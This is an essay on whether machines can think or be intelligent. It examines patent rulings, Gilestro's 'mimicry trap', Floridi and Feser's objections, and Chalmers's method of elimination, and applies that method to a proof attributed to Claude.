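The court said it didn't need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention, because the statute settled the question. It therefore didn't decide whether DABUS had come up with anything. South Africa, whose patent office checks an application's form but not its substance, granted Thaler a patent in 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. The program was the same in South Africa and the United States, so the different outcomes were due entirely to the law.

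One possible argument that machines can't have original technical ideas uses "invent" in two senses. Its first premise, that machines can't invent, is true only in the legal sense. Its second, that whoever has an original technical idea has invented something, is true only in the ordinary sense. A company can't be an inventor under the Patent Act either, but that doesn't mean its engineers have no ideas.

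A critic could point out that American courts decide who invented something by asking who formed a definite idea of it "in the mind". This suggests that judges associate inventing with having a mind. But they developed the test to choose between rival human inventors, all of whom had minds, so it doesn't help us decide what else might have one.

### The mimicry trap

Many people who deny that machines think don't say how they define thinking. They accept that a result is impressive but say it is only imitation. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that this reply often contains an unstated definition. He thinks researchers have treated bees and language models in similar ways.

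The trap has three parts. People begin with a commitment that a certain kind of thing can't have some ability. The thing then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. To keep their commitment, they redescribe the evidence as imitation, instinct or surface pattern. Gilestro accepts that each part can be reasonable by itself. A parrot that says "good morning" is imitating, for example. The parts form a trap only when no possible evidence could change the verdict, and he calls the result "a stipulation in empirical clothing". He regards anthropodenial and anthropofabulation as special cases of this trap.

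He offers seven tests for spotting it.

| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Are you saying that the machine lacks something nobody could observe? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow just from what kind of thing it is? |
| Consistency | Would you apply the same standard to people? |
| Goal-post | Did you change the standard after a machine met it? |
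| Mechanism | Do you dismiss what it does because of how it does it? |
| Contamination | Do you count its training against it, but not a person's education? |

Gilestro considers failing any of the first three enough for a diagnosis. The other four are only symptoms, since a single complaint about a machine's method or training data may be fair. A sceptic can avoid the trap by naming a measurable result that would count as intelligence equally in a human, an animal or a machine, and by naming it before a machine achieves it.

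One of his examples is a study by Loru and colleagues, who asked six language models and a group of people without special training to judge the credibility of various news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, but said of the people's failure only that they used less consistent indicators. This looks like a double standard. It is still reasonable to ask whether the models' training data included the experts' opinions of those sources, because a person who had seen the answers wouldn't get full credit either.

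The tests can show that a claim is conceptual, but they can't show that it is mistaken. For example, a machine that sorts ballots doesn't vote. No performance by the machine would change our minds about that, we can't find the missing ingredient by examining the machine, and the conclusion follows from what voting is and what the machine is. The claim therefore seems to fail all three of the decisive tests, even though it is true.

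These tests are most useful against people who present a conceptual claim as a discovery about machines. Someone who openly says that "thinks" is a word like "votes" has already answered the falsifiability test, and the remaining dispute is whether "thinks" is that kind of word.

### Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her poetry because they didn't believe an African woman could have written it. According to Gilestro, eighteen prominent Bostonians, including the governor, then questioned her on the classics. The literary scholar Joanna Brooks has argued that no such meeting took place, but eighteen men did sign a statement that Wheatley was the author, and it appeared in her book the next year.

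The statement answered the doubt about authorship but didn't change Thomas Jefferson's opinion. He wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that religion had produced "a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet", and that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro points out that Jefferson named no technical fault in them. It is hard to see what could have shown that Wheatley was a poet if skilful poems couldn't. Her reading and education, which any poet needs, also became grounds for saying that she had merely absorbed what others wrote.

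Gilestro compares only the form of the two mistakes. He says the wrongs done to enslaved Africans are "categorically incommensurable" with anything at issue in the debate about language models. His argument that today's sceptics are wrong doesn't depend on the history.

Another necessary limit is that Jefferson's readers had overwhelming reason, apart from the poems, to believe that Wheatley thought as other poets do. She was a human who had learned English as a child and could talk about what she had read. We have no comparable background knowledge about a language model, so doubt about the model may be reasonable where doubt about Wheatley was not. A defender of the human-only thesis would also say that Wheatley obviously could think, since she was human. The example shows how a definition can protect an error from evidence, but we have to find out separately whether the human-only thesis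 is an error.

### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

Gilestro considers Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who works on information and digital ethics, the clearest case of a contemporary writer in the trap. Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning.
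3. So language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro objects that if we accept premises 1 and 2, no observation of a model's behaviour can count against 3. He concludes that the argument is tautological unless Floridi defends premise 2 with testable criteria.

The first half of this objection proves little, because it applies to every valid argument. If all mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, then whales breathe air, and no observation of whales could change that while we kept both premises. But a whale that breathed water would make us give up one of the premises. Similarly, evidence that a model processes meanings would count against premise 2. The objection succeeds only if Floridi wouldn't accept any such evidence.

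Floridi's writing partly defends him against the charge of circular reasoning. Premise 2 draws on his 2023 article on ChatGPT, which describes language models as doing statistically what people do by understanding. This is a claim about how the programs work, and it could be false. As Gilestro acknowledges, the article also cited failures as evidence, including brittleness and mistakes in simple mathematics. Floridi wouldn't need this evidence if his conclusion were true by definition. Gilestro's better complaint is the separate one that Floridi has moved the goalposts, because newer models have overcome several of these failures and his verdict has stayed the same.

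Floridi doesn't defend the human-only thesis either, since his 2023 article contrasts language models with the cognitive processes of animals as well as people. He also gives machines more credit than many sceptics do, because he thinks they can be agents without having minds. He counts something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state by itself and can adapt its behaviour.

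Floridi's best reply to Gilestro starts from the dishwasher, an example he has used elsewhere. A dishwasher cleans plates as well as a person does, but it works differently and needs no intelligence, because we built a box in which hot water and a fixed routine are enough. Floridi could say that engineers have likewise built language models that produce good essays without the understanding people need to write them. The quality of an essay would then not be good evidence of understanding, and we would have to look at how the model wrote it.

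This makes the disagreement empirical, and some evidence suggests that premise 2 is too simple. Gilestro cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without any pictures or descriptions of the board. They could recover an accurate record of the position from the model's internal states. In a similar experiment on chess, Karvonen could even tell which pieces were pinned. A model that tracks the position does more than record which moves often follow which.

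Floridi could answer that a board position is also a formal structure, and that knowing where the black pieces are is not knowing anything about the world outside the game. In 2025 he and two co-authors argued that language models get around the *symbol grounding problem* (how symbols come to be about things) without solving it. This reply is consistent, but it changes what would count as evidence. Floridi would have to say whether a robot that learned the word "cup" by handling cups would be processing a meaning. If so, his argument is about language models trained on text, and some other machine might be intelligent. If not, he needs to say what else the robot lacks. Gilestro says he has found no answer to this question in Floridi's work and would withdraw the charge of tautology if Floridi gave one.

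### The case for saying yes

People who say that machines *are* intelligent can also build the answer into a definition. In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the evidence clearly shows it does. They began with a common informal definition, by which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Such a system must perform strongly in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

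Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the article by Chen and colleagues as offering three tiers of evidence rather than a single test. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. According to the article, leading language models had already reached the first two. Chen and colleagues think this is more than we ask of each other, since we credit people with general intelligence without looking inside their heads.

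In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser makes three objections to the definition, the first being that it may be circular. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, then the definition reduces intelligence to the ability to do what requires intelligence.

Feser's second objection is that the definition is too broad. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that the evidence is clear because what he has dug up is yellow. Even if the miner has found gold, he hasn't shown it, since pyrite would fit the same definition. Likewise, Feser says, a definition of intelligence that mentions only what a system can do would also cover a mere simulation of intelligence.

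His third objection is that doing mathematics and science is a result of intelligence, not its essence. Similarly, water is clear because of its chemical composition, but its clarity isn't what makes it water.

The comparison with gold is partly unfair to the Nature article. A miner can check much more than colour. Gold is far denser than pyrite, it flattens under a hammer where pyrite crumbles, and nitric acid doesn't dissolve it. People used tests like these to recognize gold long before anyone knew about atoms. The article's tiers are more like this set of tests than like a glance at the colour, and someone who passed all of them would be hard to dismiss as a fake.

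But testing for gold works only because other metals fail some of the tests. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the Nature article among philosophers, Tim Maudlin points out that a giant look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. So the article's definition fails if it includes only performance, although performance may still be good evidence about machines that people can build.

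Maudlin also explains why the same performance might be stronger evidence of thought in a person than in a machine. We can usually recognize fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, we would be right to stop trusting our eyes. Gilestro imagines, conversely, that a space probe from another civilization contains a system identical to one of our language models. He suspects that many people would more readily call this system intelligent than an identical one made by a company. He admits that a thing's origin is evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep once we have looked inside. If we doubt that a fruit is real, it makes sense to cut it open and check.

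The definition also changes during the article, as Daniel Story complains on the Daily Nous page. It first measures a system against what humans can do. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. They could reply to Story that moving one's limbs isn't a *cognitive* task, but then the definition would depend almost entirely on the word "cognitive", which was Feser's first complaint.

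They treat autonomy similarly. They accept that current models don't set their own goals, but say that an intelligent thing needn't do so, and compare the models to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. Another reader, Will Conner, wanted much more argument here. Some philosophers think that an intelligent being must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. These philosophers could deny that something that only answers questions is generally intelligent, so the oracle illustrates the opposing view but doesn't support it.

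Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, complains that defining intelligence by benchmark scores means mistaking better and better approximations for intelligence itself. This warning is sound when a model does well on a test and badly on slightly different problems. But if a system succeeded on every kind of problem we could invent, calling its abilities an approximation would need some other justification.

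### Do the critics' own definitions do better?

Gilestro defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, especially new ones, through flexible and suitable behaviour. This definition avoids the circularity that Feser found in the Nature article, because it doesn't mention cognition. Evidence can also show that a system doesn't meet it, for example if a program did well on familiar problems but failed on new ones.

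The definition may not be neutral. Gilestro says that functionalism is what remains of a definition after we remove every part that nothing a system does could falsify. This removes any requirement about a system's origin or experience before anyone has argued about it, and Floridi, Feser and Searle would all object. The word "goals" is also contentious, because Hacker and Long would say that a chess program has no goals and only serves its users' purposes. Gilestro admits that a language model without further training has no goals of its own, and he attributes intelligence mainly to whole systems with tools and memory. That leaves open whether such a system's goals are its own, and the definition doesn't specify whether they must be.

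He sometimes forgets how modest his definition is. Early in the paper, he says he isn't stipulating that functionalism wins, only asking critics to specify what else they require. Near the end, he writes that if we define intelligence functionally, anyone who denies "real" intelligence to a system with all the functional marks is redefining the word "mid-argument". This is true only of critics who accepted the functional definition.

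His argument from probability doesn't fill the gap. Suppose a sceptic says that intelligence needs a hidden essence, *E*, which makes no difference to how a system behaves or works inside. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds on *E* as follows:

new odds on E = old odds on E × P(evidence | E) ÷ P(evidence | not E)

If the evidence is equally likely with or without *E*, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Gilestro concludes that *E* is superfluous, like the ether that physicists once thought carried light. The argument works well against someone who believes in an undetectable essence. It doesn't apply to Floridi's dishwasher or Maudlin's look-up table, because we could find how each differs from a person by looking inside. If we applied the argument to banknotes, it would wrongly imply that a perfect forgery is no different from a genuine note, when the two do differ, though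 only in their history.

Even if Gilestro's whole argument succeeds, someone could agree that language models are intelligent in his sense and still ask whether they think. He distinguishes intelligence from understanding, cognition and agency, and says that a sceptic can reasonably accept the first and deny the others.

Feser defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. This definition is plausible and doesn't mention human beings. We could use it to investigate machines, for example by checking whether a model that has learned a concept from one set of problems can use it correctly in an unfamiliar argument.

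Feser says we already know that machines only imitate intelligence, because that is all computers are designed to do. He compares them to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller. However astonishing their tricks are, we know they aren't real magic, because they're done by sleight of hand. Feser calls this "a simple and straightforward conceptual point" about the magicians' methods, rather than the best explanation of the evidence, and he thinks the same is true of AI.

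The comparison works for magic because real magic would, by definition, need supernatural means. Reasoning isn't obviously defined by its means. An imitation can also do the real thing, as a model aeroplane does when it flies, though a flight simulator stays on the ground. Whether a computer proving a theorem is more like the model or the simulator depends on whether its method is a way of reasoning, and anyone who calls the method mimicry is assuming that it isn't.

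Feser argues that programs respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings, so more data only makes the simulation more convincing. But a neuron also responds only to physical properties, such as electrical charge and the chemicals around it. Feser can answer this, because he argues in his book *Immortal Souls* that human thought isn't wholly physical. If he is right, he has a real argument against machine thought, but it rests on a controversial theory of human beings and isn't the simple conceptual point he describes. Without that theory, his argument begs the question against the Nature article, which is the same fault he finds in the article.

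### Banning the disputed word

When each side suspects the other of winning by definition, it can help to stop using the disputed word. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to do this, starting with a story by the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it or beside it. Once we have said this, we can only disagree about what "go round" means.

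Most disputes are harder to sort out, because people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers calls his procedure the *method of elimination*. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were originally arguing about.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the original dispute was probably about the word.

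Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing about it would lead reasonable people to agree about the rest. People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if the argument is about whether Pluto is a planet, people who drop the word "planet" may find that they agree about its size, orbit and neighbours and have nothing left to disagree about.

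The result depends on who is arguing. If two astronomers disagree about Pluto because one is wrong about its size, their dispute isn't verbal. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on what the disputed sentence means, miss some cases in philosophy. Chalmers offers the method only as a rule of thumb, but it is still a good way to find out what people who disagree about machine thought expect to be different if they are right.

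### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved way of stretching and turning a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller flat part of the space into itself. In a space with finitely many dimensions, some line is always mapped into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no for a broader class of infinite-dimensional spaces, but had not settled the most natural case, called Hilbert space. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof that the answer was yes for Hilbert space, then withdrew it after a gap appeared. The new paper proves that the answer is no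 by constructing a counterexample.

Readers could still argue for a long time about whether Claude thought. The method of elimination requires us to drop "think", "reason" and "understand" and try more specific sentences.

**"Claude reached a new valid proof."** Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that it does, and that the proof covers Hilbert space and not just the broader class. The proof also passed three separate checkers. When the auditors removed the requirement that the flat part be "closed", a technical condition without which the result is false, the proof failed, as it should. The proof is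 therefore valid, and it settles a question that had been open for decades.

A more interesting question is how much of the proof was Claude's own. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from a related OpenAI result. Both constructions are made of blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart, while Claude's links copies of the same block with small disturbances. A human mathematician who did this would cite the earlier paper, as Claude's paper does, and would still get credit for the new step. It is still unclear how Claude found that step, for instance whether it tried many variations blindly or worked out in advance why linking the blocks would help.

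Nobody has shown or refuted that Claude had felt experience while it worked. The proof would be equally valid either way, so it can't help us decide. Masley and Gilestro attribute thought or intelligence to machines without claiming that machines feel anything, so they can agree with a sceptic that the question is open.

**"A human did it."** No human found the proof. But people trained the model, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The proof also relies on ideas that many mathematicians had developed. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about how to divide the credit.

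| With "thought" banned | Agreed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reached a new valid proof | the proof is valid and settles the problem | how the model found the new step |
| Claude had felt experience | the proof doesn't show it | whether it did, and what would be evidence |
| A human did it | no human found the proof, though people contributed to it | how to share the credit |

Some real disagreements about Claude remain under the ban because they aren't about the word "thought". Floridi could say that the model never connected its symbols with anything in the world, though that would matter less in pure mathematics than in a conversation about cups. Feser could say that no purely physical process can grasp a universal concept such as *space*. We would have to ban "grasp" as well, but he could restate his view as the claim that some human abilities don't depend wholly on the brain.

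But someone might accept everything in the middle column, have no theory about brains or souls, and have no reason to deny that Claude thought except that Claude isn't human. The dispute with that person is only about the word "thought", because without that word their claim is just that no human found the proof, which everyone already accepts.

The defender's one remaining reply relies on an exception Chalmers allows for words that express ideas so basic that we have no other words for them. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would still be real. Perhaps "thinks" is basic in this way, and banning it only stops the defender from stating a real disagreement. This is reasonable for "feels", since it is hard to explain what feeling is to anyone who doesn't already know. But it doesn't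 help someone who says that thinking is *by definition* something human beings do. A person who can define the word can replace it with the definition, and we have just seen that the definition leaves nothing to argue about.

Chalmers also describes a way of keeping the word "think" by splitting it in two. Let "think₁" mean working through a problem to a conclusion, by whatever method turns out to qualify, and "think₂" mean doing so as a human being. Then Claude didn't think₂, and whether it thought₁ depends partly on how it found the proof. Someone may still want the plain word to have the second meaning. Chalmers accepts that such choices can matter a great deal, because words like "torture" and "marriage" affect how we treat people whatever a philosopher says about their two senses. "Think" also carries some prestige, which may matter to a journal's editors when they decide whether to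 list Claude as an author. But the editors would then be making a rule, like the one in the Patent Act, and they could justify it without claiming to have discovered anything about Claude.
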